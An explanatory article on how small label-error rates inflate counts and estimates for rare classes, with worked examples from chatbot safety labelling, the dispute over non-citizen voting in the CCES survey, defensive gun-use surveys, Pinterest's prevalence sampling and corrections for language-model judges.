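# How label errors distort estimates for rare classes in large training datasets

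## Label errors, rare classes and the argument that errors average out

Supervised machine learning trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on labeled examples. Paid annotators assign many of the labels and other programs assign the rest, and both make mistakes. *Label noise* is disagreement between an example's recorded label and its true class.

Even famous datasets contain many label errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten widely used image, text and audio datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each one, or each of a sample in the two largest datasets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits; about 6% for the validation images of ImageNet, which sorts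 photographs into 1,000 categories; and 10% for the sketches in QuickDraw.

These are lower bounds, since the workers saw only what the algorithm had flagged. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images from scratch and found about 12% of the original labels wrong, twice the earlier estimate. An older human relabelling puts the share at 15.7%. Measuring label noise requires a *verified sample*, a subset whose labels someone has checked by a method trusted as correct, but *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that these two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images.

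Many practitioners think errors on this scale matter little if the dataset is large. Northcutt and colleagues mention past research that reached this conclusion, partly because deep learning is reputed to be naturally robust to wrong labels. Much of the evidence comes from datasets whose classes are about equally common. The categories people most want to catch, such as fraud or requests for help with a weapon, tend to be a tiny share of the data, and the same error rate can distort estimates for rare classes more.

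### A rare class in numbers

The *rare class*, or positive class, is the infrequent category of interest. Its members are *positives*, and all other examples are *negatives*. The *base rate*, written π, is the true share of positives in the data, and it can be very low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that at such low rates small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers a lot.

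Two rates describe the labelling errors. The *false-alarm label rate*, f, is the share of truly negative examples that are labelled positive. The *missed-label rate*, m, is the share of truly positive examples that are labelled negative.

As a running example, take 10 million conversations with a chatbot, of which 1,000 are dangerous, so π is 0.01%. Suppose the labelling process has a false-alarm rate f of 0.1% and a miss rate m of 10%. It then labels 900 of the dangerous conversations correctly and misses the other 100. It also wrongly labels 9,999 of the 9,999,000 harmless conversations as dangerous.

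| | Labelled dangerous | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly dangerous | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Truly harmless | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

Only 10,099 labels in 10 million are wrong, so the labels are 99.9% accurate. Yet of the 10,899 conversations labelled dangerous, 9,999 are harmless. The *contamination*, c, is the share of labelled positives that are truly negative, and here it is 92%. *Label precision*, the share of labelled positives that are truly positive, is the remaining 8%. In general

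c = f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + (1 − m)π].

Contamination is this high because the base rate is so low. With the same f and m but a base rate of 10%, it would be about 1%. Recognising every dangerous conversation (m = 0) would barely help, since contamination would still be 91%. Lowering f would help much more, but it would have to fall to 0.009%, or one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless conversations, before even half of the labelled positives were genuine. The cleanest dataset that Northcutt and colleagues examined had an overall error rate of 0.15%. That figure does not translate directly into an f for chatbot traffic, because most harmless conversations look nothing like dangerous ones and an annotator would rarely mislabel them. Still, the 0.1% assumed for f is hardly pessimistic.

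Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. An annotator who marked every conversation harmless without reading any would make 1,000 errors instead of 10,099 and score 99.99%.

Similar quantities describe a *detector*, a classifier that flags suspected positives among new inputs. Its *recall* is the share of true positives that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of true negatives that it flags. Its *precision* is the share of flagged inputs that are truly positive. These terms describe the detector's output, whereas f, m and c describe the labels, and a detector may be better or worse than the labels it was trained on.

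The low base rate affects detectors in the same way, though. OpenAI compares the problem to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Label errors also distort a detector's scores. Suppose a perfect detector flagged exactly the 1,000 dangerous conversations in the running example. Scored against the recorded labels, its precision would be 90%, because 100 of its correct flags would count as mistakes. Its recall would be only 8%, because 9,999 safe conversations mislabeled as dangerous would count as misses.

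### How errors fall on the examples

An error rate doesn't show which examples are mislabeled. Under *flat noise*, every example of a class is equally likely to be mislabeled, whatever its content. An annotator who accidentally presses the wrong key once in a thousand labels produces flat noise, and in this case the rate is also the same for both classes.

Error rates often differ between classes, and the noise is then *class-dependent*. In the running example, the rate is 10% for dangerous conversations and 0.1% for harmless ones. *RePOPE* (2025) found a real case by relabelling POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. There were substantially more errors among the "yes" labels than among the "no" labels. Class-dependent noise can still be flat, as long as every member of a class has the same chance of being mislabelled.

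With *content-dependent noise*, some examples of a class are mislabeled more often than others. A student's question about why two cleaning products should never be mixed and a question about train times are both harmless, but a hurried annotator will mark the student's question dangerous far more often. The general reason, according to Diochnos (2026) in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, is that examples near the boundary between two classes can look almost alike while belonging to different ones, so a person or a machine finds them hard to tell apart. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) corrupts the same data ten times and shows that class-dependent errors spread evenly across each class, while errors produced with a language model repeatedly hit the same examples.

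That repetition limits the benefit of collecting several labels for each example and taking a majority vote. The vote removes slips, because two annotators seldom slip on the same example, but if most annotators misread the cleaning-products question, the majority label will be wrong too. Volkov and colleagues make the same point about crowd labelling, where majority votes reduce random errors but leave systematic annotator bias in place.

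(The literature has its own acronyms for these patterns, and they are a trap. NCAR, "noisy completely at random", means one flat rate for everything. Authors disagree about the other two. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) files content-dependent errors under NNAR, "noisy not at random", while Diochnos files most of them under NAR, "noisy at random", and keeps NNAR for deliberate corruption by an adversary.)

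### Random error and bias

*Random error* is the part of a result that would change if someone repeated the labelling. The hope that errors average out rests on the fact that random error, relative to the total, shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. In the running example, the expected number of false alarms is 9,999, and the actual number would typically vary from that by about 100 in either direction, or 1%. With a hundred times as many conversations, the expected number would be 999,900 and the typical variation about 1,000, or 0.1%.

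*Bias* is the part of the error that remains on average, however often the labelling is repeated or however large the dataset grows. Contamination in the billion-conversation dataset is still 92%, because false alarms and correct labels have increased in the same proportion. The extra data only reduces the random variation around that percentage. Errors in opposite directions cancel fully in a total only when they are equally numerous, and here 9,999 errors add to the labelled positives while 100 subtract from them.

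### The dilution argument

None of this shows how the errors affect a classifier trained on the labels. According to the *dilution argument*, label errors in a large dataset become harmless when correct labels far outnumber them. This argument is stronger than one would expect from the 92% figure.

Suppose that 10,000 of the harmless conversations are nearly identical requests for a soup recipe, and that 50 of the dangerous ones ask for the same forbidden thing in much the same words. With flat noise, about 10 of the soup requests are wrongly labelled "dangerous", and about 45 of the 50 dangerous requests are labelled correctly. A classifier that learns the most common label for each kind of conversation gets both kinds right. This works because the 9,999 false alarms are spread over nearly 10 million harmless conversations, while 900 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations have the correct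 label. A classifier can therefore make the right decisions even when most of the conversations labelled "dangerous" are harmless.

Experiments with images support the idea under favourable conditions. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, added randomly mislabelled examples to ImageNet until half the training labels were wrong. Accuracy on the full set of 1.28 million images rose from 73.8% to 74.8%, which they attribute to the extra computation in the noisy runs. On a subset with ten classes, it fell from 62.3% to 50.8%. They conclude that enough correct signal can dominate the noise.

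Random errors in a dataset with 1,000 classes spread over 999 wrong labels, so no single wrong label gets many of them. This does not carry over to detection. With only two classes, every mislabeled harmless conversation is counted as dangerous.

In the dilution argument as defined here, the correct labels dilute the errors. Some papers use "diluted" the other way round, for clean examples outnumbered by noisy ones. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) train networks on such data and speak of diluting each clean example with up to 100 randomly labelled ones.

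The argument needs four premises:

1. Errors do not depend on content.
2. The correct label stays the most common one for every kind of input.
3. What the user wants is the most probable label, and not a count or a probability.
4. There are enough examples of every kind.

The sections that follow test these premises for rare classes. The running example already gives some idea of where the strain will come.

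The assumption that errors do not depend on content is popular partly because it is convenient. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, adopt it as standard and point out that it gives a clear mathematical relationship between the noisy data and the true classes. But suppose the 9,999 false alarms all fell on a group of 15,000 harmless chemistry questions. The values of f, m and overall accuracy would be unchanged, but two thirds of the chemistry questions would carry the wrong label, and a classifier that learned the most common label would treat harmless chemistry as dangerous. More data with the same pattern of errors would only make the classifier more confident in that mistake. Content-dependent errors can be milder, and if no more than a few per cent of the chemistry questions were mislabelled, the correct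 label would still be the most common. The danger for a rare class is that a false-alarm rate that looks negligible over all negatives can be very high among the small share of negatives that resemble the positives.

Because the argument covers only the most probable label, it also leaves out much of what people do with rare classes. Counting dangerous conversations from the labels gives 10,899, when the true number is 1,000. Probabilities estimated from the labels can be wrong too. Among the soup recipes, the estimate is that one conversation in a thousand is dangerous, ten times the base rate, although none of them is. A safety team may well want to review a conversation that has a 5% chance of being dangerous, even though its most probable label is by far "harmless". Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that the lowest average error is the wrong goal when classifying tumours, because calling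 a malignant tumour benign is so much worse than the reverse.

Only 1,000 of the 10 million conversations are dangerous, and these may be of many different kinds. If five conversations represent some form of attack, the chance that most of their labels are wrong is below 1%. That chance rises to 10% when the attack appears in a single conversation, because there is no majority to correct a wrong label. Diochnos describes a larger sample as one basic defence against noisy examples, but at a base rate of 0.01%, each additional dangerous example requires on average another 10,000 conversations, which also add about ten false alarms.

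## Counting a rare class with imperfect labels

The dilution argument does not apply to counts, because each wrong label changes the total by one, and adding correct labels does not offset that change, however many there are.

### The bias formula

The expected share of positive labels is the sum of the positives that the labelling process recognises and the negatives that it labels positive by mistake:

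labelled share = (1 − m)π + f(1 − π).

Subtracting the true share π leaves f(1 − π) − mπ, and dividing by π gives the error relative to the truth:

relative bias = f/π − (m + f).

In the running example, f/π is 10 and m + f is 0.101, so the relative bias is about 9.9 and the count is about eleven times the true number.

The derivation doesn't depend on which examples are mislabeled, because the rates f and m are averages over a class. Flat noise and content-dependent noise with the same averages give the same expected count. Label errors therefore distort counts even under flat noise, the case most favorable to the dilution argument.

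False alarms can distort the count of a rare class far more than missed labels can. A miss rate of 10% lowers the count by 10%, and missing every positive gives a bias of −100%, the largest that misses can cause. The bias from false alarms has no such limit because the formula divides the false-alarm rate f by the class's prevalence π, so the same f does twice the relative damage if the class is half as common. False alarms can come from any example outside the class, which for a rare class is nearly the whole dataset, while misses can come only from the positives.

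This is what the same labelling process (f = 0.1%, m = 10%) does to 10 million conversations at different base rates:

| Base rate | True positives | Labelled positives | Labelled ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 909,000 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 99,900 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 18,990 | 1.9 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 10,899 | 10.9 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 10,090 | 101 |

The errors cancel when the base rate is f/(m + f), which here is just under 1%. A team that tested its labelling on data with 1% positives would find the count almost perfect and might then trust it on ordinary traffic, where it is wrong by a factor of eleven.

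The last two rows also show a problem for anyone tracking a trend. Dangerous conversations fall by 90% from one row to the next, but the labelled count falls by only 7%. Once a class is much rarer than the false-alarm rate, the count mostly measures the false-alarm rate. (Anyone who knows f and m can solve the formula for π, a correction named after Rogan and Gladen.)

A larger sample does not correct for label errors, and it makes the confidence interval more likely to miss the true value. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated to contain the true value in at least 95% of samples, but the calculation allows only for random error. In a sample of 1,000 conversations from the running example, about one on average is labeled "dangerous", and the interval is so wide that it still contains the true share about 70% of the time. With 10,000 conversations, the interval contains the true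 share only about 0.5% of the time. With 10 million, it runs from roughly 10,700 to 11,100 dangerous conversations, far above the true number of 1,000.

### Non-citizens in a very large survey

This bias is central to a long dispute among political scientists. The Cooperative Congressional Election Study (CCES), an internet survey about American politics, is unusually large, with 32,800 respondents in 2008 and 55,400 in 2010. About 1% of them said they were not US citizens. An ordinary poll would include only ten or twenty such people, but the CCES had 339 in 2008 and 489 in 2010, enough that researchers were tempted to study them as a group.

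Richman, Chattha and Earnest (2014), in *Do Non-Citizens Vote in U.S. Elections?*, used these respondents to estimate how many non-citizens vote, which is illegal almost everywhere in the United States. For 2008, the survey asked respondents whether they had voted, and a data firm, Catalist, looked for them in official voting records. Of the 339, 27 said they had definitely voted and 16 had a vote on record, but only five were in both groups.

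Their best estimate for 2008 was that 6.4% of non-citizens had voted. They based it on the respondents for whom they had both an answer and a record. Five of the 13 who said they had voted had a vote on record, as did two of the 56 who said they had not. Applying those fractions to the whole sample gives about 21 voters, roughly half of them extrapolated from those two people. With 19.4 million adult non-citizens in the country, 6.4% was 1.2 million votes, within a range of 38,000 to 2.8 million. For the 2010 midterm they estimated 2.2%. They thought it likely, though not certain, that such votes had won North Carolina for Barack Obama, and quite likely that they had given the Democrats a Senate seat in Minnesota.

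Richman and his coauthors saw the danger that some of these "non-citizens" were citizens who had ticked the wrong box. In an appendix they compared the group's race, home states and opinions on immigration with what one would expect of non-citizens, and concluded that the vast majority were genuine. That is probably right, but it isn't enough. If c is the contamination of the group, then

observed voting rate = c × (citizens' rate) + (1 − c) × (non-citizens' rate).

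If 4% of the people labeled as non-citizens are actually citizens, and 70% of citizens vote, the group will appear to have a 2.8% voting rate even if no non-citizen voted.

### One wrong box in a thousand

Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, who ran the survey, made this objection the following year in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*. They imagine a survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens in which one citizen in a thousand ticks the wrong citizenship box. About 19 of the 519 people who appear to be non-citizens, or 3.7%, are then citizens. If 70% of citizens vote, 13 of the 19 will look like non-citizen voters. That is 2.5% of the 519 (they print 2.8%), slightly more than the 2014 estimate for 2010, even if no non-citizens voted.

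The estimated number of non-citizens in this example is close to the true number, 519 instead of 500, because their base rate of 2.5% is much higher than the f of 0.1%. The errors matter more when counting non-citizens *who voted*, a far rarer class that has no members in the example. About 0.07% of all citizens are wrongly counted in this class, and since its true count is zero, any false alarm makes the estimate too high.

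Ansolabehere and colleagues then turned to real data. The CCES had interviewed about 19,500 of its 2010 respondents again in 2012. Of the 105 who said in 2012 that they were not citizens, 20 had said in 2010 that they were. People rarely lose their citizenship while living in the country, so at least one of the two answers was almost certainly wrong. Another 36 had gone from non-citizen to citizen, which naturalisation can explain. This is how the groups voted in 2010 according to the official records:

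| Answer in 2010 | Answer in 2012 | People | Vote on record in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Non-citizen | 20 | 3 |
| Non-citizen | Citizen | 36 | 1 |
| Non-citizen | Non-citizen | 85 | 0 |

None of the 85 people who gave the same answer twice had voted. The authors concluded that "the likely percent of non-citizen voters in recent US elections is 0".

Good Authority's *Methodological challenges affect study of non-citizens' voting* (2014) had already found the 20 switchers. They made up 19% of the people who said they were non-citizens in 2012, but 41% (seven of 17) of those who also said they had voted that year. For any rare class, selecting for a behaviour that is common among negatives and rare among positives raises the share of wrong labels among the apparent positives.

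### The reply

Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2017), in *A Valid Analysis of a Small Subsample*, answered on several fronts, and some of the answers are good.

They point out that 85 people are too few to show that the true rate is zero. In the full 2010 survey, 1.3% of self-declared non-citizens had a vote on record. If that were the true rate, a group of 85 would contain no voters 32% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, zero out of 85 is compatible with any rate up to about 3.5%, so the panel result does not rule out the 2.2% that the 2014 article gave for the same election.

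Next they dispute the error rate. Ansolabehere and colleagues had assumed that citizens and non-citizens misreport equally often, but non-citizens may have reasons to claim citizenship, while citizens have little reason to deny it. A third round of interviews in 2014 made it possible to check this assumption. Of 9,430 people who had twice said they were citizens, four now said they were not, an error rate of 0.042%. Of 26 who said they were non-citizens in both 2012 and 2014, three had claimed citizenship in 2010. That is 11.5% (reported as 13%), many times the rate in the first group. On this account, many of the people who changed their answer were non-citizens who had earlier claimed to be citizens.

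The switchers' voting records fit that better than they fit the critique. Richman and colleagues note that only 7% of the 56 people with inconsistent answers had voted, against 71% of consistent citizens. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 56 include people who had probably just naturalised. But even among the 20 who changed their answer from citizen to non-citizen, only three had voted, compared with the 14 expected if they were ordinary citizens. This shortfall suggests that many of the 20 were not citizens, or were citizens who seldom vote. Either way, there were fewer misclassified voters than the 0.1% model predicts. Ansolabehere and colleagues instead took the shortfall as near-certain proof that the few voters they found were citizens.

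The argument then relies heavily on the lower error rate. In the 2012 survey, 32 self-declared non-citizens had a vote on record. With an f of 0.042%, about 15 or 16 of them should be misclassified citizens, and Richman and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.00017 that error alone would produce 32. But that calculation treats 0.042% as exact, although it comes from only four errors in 9,430, which are compatible with rates from about 0.01% to 0.11%. At 0.1%, we would expect 37 misclassified citizen voters, more than enough to account for all 32. The estimate may also be too low because it leaves out everyone who had already made an error in 2010 or 2012. If some people are habitually careless with forms, excluding them leaves a group that makes fewer errors than average.

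So this part of the argument comes down to whether four or ten citizens in 10,000 tick the wrong box.

Richman and colleagues reason that if a citizen misreports their status once in a thousand times, the chance of doing so twice is one in a million, so people who twice say they are non-citizens almost certainly are. This assumes that the two errors are independent, and the researchers concede in a footnote that whatever made a person slip once may make a second slip more likely. A majority vote among annotators has the same weakness when they share a misreading.

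Free-text answers are harder to dismiss because people are unlikely to type an explanation by accident. In 2012, 192 respondents wrote that they had not voted because they were not citizens. Catalist found records for 102 of them, of whom 11 were registered to vote and two had a vote on record. One respondent wrote that a registration card had arrived by mistake and that they would not use it.

Even so, a vote on record is also a label that can be a false positive, because Catalist can match a respondent to the wrong person. One of the 85 consistent non-citizens in the panel had a vote on record for 2012. She had said in both interviews that she was not registered, and Ansolabehere and colleagues attributed the vote to a false match.

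The evidence is stronger for registration than for voting. Catalist found some record for 295 self-declared non-citizens in 2012, and 65 of them were registered. If all 65 were misclassified citizens, f would have to be at least 0.14%. Both sides' estimates are lower, but the critics' estimate is based on about 20 people, and its margin of error includes 0.14%.

*Non-Citizen Voting Revisited*, an outside assessment of the dispute, faults both sides for choosing their survey years selectively and considers opinions on immigration to be Richman's best evidence. Among the 32 self-declared non-citizens with a recorded vote, 22% wanted more border patrols, compared with 32% of those with no recorded vote, 45% of naturalised citizens and 57% of all citizens. If all 32 were misclassified citizens, their share should have been closer to the citizens' figures. But a sample of 32 is too small to reliably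 distinguish a group of only non-citizens from one in which, say, a third are citizens.

I would not expect any further analysis of these answers to fix the number.

The critics showed that if one respondent in a thousand answered the citizenship question wrongly, the errors could produce estimates as large as those published in 2014. Those estimates are therefore not evidence that non-citizens voted on that scale, though the critics did not show that none voted. Even if every answer were correct, the survey would still have a sampling problem, because YouGov drew its sample to represent adult citizens. According to *Non Citizen Voting in the United States* (2020), non-citizens were 1% of the respondents but 8% of voting-age adults, and non-citizens who volunteer for a survey about American politics may be more likely to vote than other non-citizens.

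### Checking records one by one

State officials have since checked voter rolls person by person, and Richer (2026) collects several of the results in *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*. Michigan identified 15 non-citizens among about 5.7 million people who voted in November 2024. Utah checked 2.1 million registered voters and found 27 non-citizens, 13 of whom had voted since 2018. Such audits surely miss some people, but the missed cases add few people to the total. If Michigan's officials had overlooked nine out of ten non-citizen voters, the true figure would be 150.

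Automated matching reintroduces false alarms. The Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* (August 2026) compared a commercial voter file with federal immigration and citizenship records. It classified over 128 million voters as citizens and over 24,000 as non-citizens. It used only high-confidence matches and removed anyone with evidence of citizenship before the election, including about 63,800 naturalised former green-card holders. But it gave no error rate, and a false-alarm rate of 0.019% could produce all 24,000.

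Richer quotes the election-law scholar Justin Levitt, who points out that one of the brief's own references reports false-match rates for the same linkage system, most of them above 0.019%, though for other sources and purposes. False alarms can also arise when every match is right, because children of naturalised parents can become citizens automatically without any record of it. The brief gives 400 non-citizen voters in Georgia in 2020 alone, whereas Wang, Joffe-Block and Parks (2026), in *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting*, report that an intensive state audit in 2024 found fewer than a dozen non-citizens who had ever voted there.

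The Justice Department named some 20,000 registered voters in California as likely non-citizens. Los Angeles County officials looked up 200 of them and found that nearly 40% had stated that they were born in the United States, according to ABC News' *'High percentage' of DOJ's California noncitizen voters list born in US* (2026). A department official acknowledged that the list might contain citizens and said this was why the department had asked California for help in checking it. If the 200 are typical, about 8,000 people on the list are citizens by birth, in addition to any naturalised citizens. Because California has more than 23 million registered voters, a false-alarm rate of only about 0.035% would produce that many errors.

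### Defensive gun use

Surveys of defensive gun use, in which a civilian uses a gun against an attacker, have the same problem with a much larger f. *Defensive Gun Uses*, an analysis of a national telephone survey, reports that earlier U.S. estimates ranged from 108,000 uses a year, based on the government's National Crime Victimization Survey, to 2.5 million, based on smaller telephone surveys.

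The country had roughly 190 million adults in the early 1990s, so 2.5 million uses correspond to about 1.3% of them, or about 65 people in a survey of 5,000. If the true number were 108,000, only about three people in such a survey would have a real case to report. The other 62 or so reports could come from a little over 1% of the remaining respondents inventing an incident, misjudging what happened or remembering an older one as recent.

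David Hemenway made this argument in two papers in 1997, using the theory of screening for rare diseases. The summary in Harvard School of Public Health's *Gun Threats and Self Defense Gun Use* adds that other available evidence did not support claims of many millions of uses a year. Defenders of the high figures replied that people are more likely to hide a gun use than to invent one, since it may have been illegal. But a survey can still overestimate gun use when that is true. *Defensive Gun Uses* takes the extreme case in which every true user conceals the incident. In the formula, m is then 100% and the labelled share is f(1 − π), so false reports alone, at a rate of 1.3%, still yield an estimate of about 2.5 million uses.

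The low estimate also has a weakness, because the crime survey asks about self-defence only after a respondent has reported being the victim of a crime. It therefore misses anyone who defended themselves but did not mention the crime. The same rule means that most respondents are never asked about self-defence, so they cannot falsely report it. Because self-defence is so rare, the rule prevents far more false reports than the number of real cases it is likely to miss.

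## Correcting a rare-class count with a verified sample

The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the base rate from the labelled share, p = (1 − m)π + f(1 − π). The right-hand side rearranges to f + (1 − m − f)π, so subtracting f and dividing by 1 − m − f gives

π = (p − f) / (1 − m − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the running example p is 0.10899%, so the formula gives 0.00899% / 0.899 = 0.01%, the true base rate.

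The correction works so well here because f and m are given. In practice, people have to estimate them by comparing recorded labels with checked labels in a verified sample.

### How well f has to be known

The numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, 0.109% and 0.1%, so a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. If the verified sample gives an f of 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the estimated number of dangerous conversations is −112. If it gives 0.09%, the estimate is 2,112. Errors in m matter much less. Using an m of 20% instead of 10% still gives an estimate of 1,125.

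An error in f generally moves the estimate of π by slightly more than the error itself, so f has to be known to within a small fraction of π. For a standard error of 20% on π, which is 0.002 percentage points, the standard error of f can be at most 0.0018 points. A share f measured on n verified negatives has a standard error of √(f(1 − f)/n), so this precision requires about three million verified negatives. That sample size accounts only for the uncertainty about f. The number of false alarms in the 10 million conversations also has a standard deviation of about 100 from chance alone, which adds a standard error of 11% on π even if f is known exactly.

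The estimate falls below zero about one time in five with 100,000 verified negatives, and about four times in ten with 10,000. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of language models that recommend products and films, estimated f for the film catalogue MovieLens from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Verifying three million random conversations would make the correction unnecessary. About 300 of them would be dangerous, and counting those would give π with a relative standard error of 6%. For a relative standard error of 20%, a random sample of 250,000 with about 25 dangerous conversations is enough. Rogan–Gladen is more attractive when f is already known from another source or is well below π.

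### Checking only the labelled positives

Checking only conversations already labelled "dangerous" takes far less work. About 280 checks, of which about 23 will find a truly dangerous conversation, give an estimated label precision of 8%, with a relative standard error of 20%. Multiplying this precision by the 10,899 labelled positives gives about 900 correctly labelled dangerous conversations, plus or minus 180. This removes the false alarms from the count without an estimate of f. Teams can measure the precision of a deployed safety detector in the same way.

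These checks give no information about the 100 dangerous conversations that the labelling missed. Those are spread among 9,989,101 unflagged conversations, about 1 in 100,000, so finding 25 of them would take about 2.5 million checks. A reviewer who read 30,000 unflagged conversations and found no dangerous ones could conclude with 95% confidence only that the labelling missed fewer than about 1,000.

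If the miss rate m is known from another source, dividing by 1 − m completes the correction: 900 / 0.9 = 1,000. A team might estimate m by running its labelling process on dangerous conversations written by its own testers, but testers may write more obvious examples than real users do. If the process missed 10% of the testers' examples but 50% of real dangerous conversations, the estimate would be 556 instead of 1,000. This undercount is serious, but it is a smaller error than the elevenfold overcount in the raw labels.

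Label precision also has to be measured again whenever the base rate changes. If dangerous conversations became ten times rarer, precision would fall from 8% to 0.9%, and reaching the same 20% relative standard error would take about 2,800 checks.

### Sampling by risk

Reviewers can cover both groups and still concentrate on the one more likely to contain dangerous conversations. In risk-weighted sampling, a model gives every conversation a risk score, and conversations with higher scores have a higher chance of being checked. Each dangerous conversation that reviewers find then counts as 1/q, where q was its chance of selection. Over many samples, a dangerous conversation is selected a fraction q of the time and counts as 1/q when it is, so it contributes q × 1/q = 1 on average. This holds for any score as long as every conversation has a nonzero chance of selection, so a poor score makes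 the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The recorded label can serve as a crude score. Suppose reviewers check 2,600 of the flagged conversations and 27,400 of the unflagged ones. Each dangerous conversation they find counts as 4.2 if it was flagged and as 365 if it was not. These 30,000 checks give an estimate with a standard error of 20%, while a simple random sample would need 250,000 checks to reach the same precision. The calculation does not require knowing f or m.

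Individual estimates differ from this average, however. In about three samples out of four, reviewers find none of the missed conversations and the estimate is about 900. In the others they find at least one, and each one found adds 365 to the estimate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in tests of language models. Where the sampling had covered the smallest share of the known failures, the reweighted estimates fell far below a direct count, or far above it when a single rare failure accounted for the whole estimate.

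To limit this, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), on models that fail extremely rarely, mixes the risk-weighted draws with ordinary random ones. If a tenth of the draws are ordinary, no item can count more than ten times what it would in a simple random sample. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) first divides the data into groups and weights by risk within each, which protects against badly calibrated scores. The ideal design would select only true positives, but that would require already knowing the labels.

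### Pinterest's daily measurement

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk-weighted system that has run daily for over a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. The system estimates the share of *views* that went to content breaking a given policy, so an image seen a million times counts a million times as much as one seen once.

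Each item gets a sampling weight

w = Cᵛ(sᵞ + ε),

where C is its number of views that day and s is a risk score from the company's safety models. Pinterest sets both exponents, v and γ, to 1, so the weight is roughly views times risk. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection, and an item with no score yet can get the day's median. A language model then labels the sampled items, following a policy prompt that subject experts have reviewed. The estimate is the sum of C/q over the items labelled as violations, divided by the sum of C/q over the whole sample, where q is an item's chance of being drawn.

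Compared with sampling by views alone, the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. In a simulation with 0.5% violations, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising γ to 4 increased the share of violations in the sample to a fifth, but made the interval 2.9 times wider than at γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. In a simulation with an outdated risk model, the interval widened by up to 63% while the bias stayed below 0.3%, as the theory predicts.

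Reweighting corrects for how the sample was drawn, but not for wrong labels. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which the false-positive rate f and the base rate are both 0.1%. About half of the measured violations are false, and with a miss rate of 10% the measured level is 90% too high. They therefore tune the labelling prompt to keep false positives down, subject to a limit on misses. They also treat a sudden rise in the measured level as suspect, since label errors inflate the figure for a rare class. When an alert fires, they relabel the same items and send the most influential positives to experts.

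They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the estimated f reaches about a tenth of the measured level, or when the gap between the language model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. For a rare class, f divided by the measured level is almost exactly the contamination, so the first condition is met once about 10% of the labelled positives are false. In the running example, that ratio is 92%.

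That is a sensible threshold, but checking whether f falls below it can require a large sample. If the measured level is 0.01%, f has to be below 0.001%, and showing that takes about 300,000 verified negatives without a single false alarm. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues size their validation samples around the negatives. Pinterest keeps its absolute levels confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often its policies cross the threshold.

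Label errors may also be more common on content that many people see. Suppose 1% of harmless images are popular and close to the policy line, and they receive 20% of the views. If the labeller wrongly flags 2% of these and 0.05% of the rest, f is 0.07% per image but 0.44% per view. Correcting a count of views requires the per-view rate, but an ordinary validation set would give something closer to the per-image rate. Dobi and colleagues handle this by using the same risk-weighted sampling and reweighting for the verified sample as for the daily sample.

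Their own quality tests illustrate why f should not be measured on a convenient test set. In one policy area, a majority vote of three language-model labels had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer, so the reviewer's rate on those items was at least 2.7%. With an f of 2.7%, a miss rate of 10% and a base rate of 0.1%, 97% of labelled positives would be false. The test items are useful for comparing labellers, but they were presumably much harder than ordinary content, so an f measured on them would badly distort the correction.

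### Counts made by language-model judges

Much of the recent work on these corrections concerns *language-model judges*, models that mark another model's answers as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. Their verdicts are noisy labels too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of turning verdicts into an estimate and gives the assumptions behind each.

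| Method | Calculation | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share | Share that the judge marks positive | The judge's two kinds of error cancel |
| Verified sample alone | Share of true positives in the verified sample | Same base rate in the sample and the target data |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI) | Raw share, minus the judge's average error in the verified sample | Same average error in both |
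| Conditional calibration | Judge's positives × label precision, plus judge's negatives × the share of them that are misses | Same label precision and same share of misses in both |
| Rogan–Gladen | (p − f) / (1 − m − f) | Same f and m in both |

Only the last method stays valid when the base rate differs between the verified sample and the target data but the judge's error rates for each class stay the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation in which half the target answers were correct and the share of correct answers in the verified sample ranged from 25% to 75%. This is an advantage for a rare class, because people often build verified samples with extra positives.

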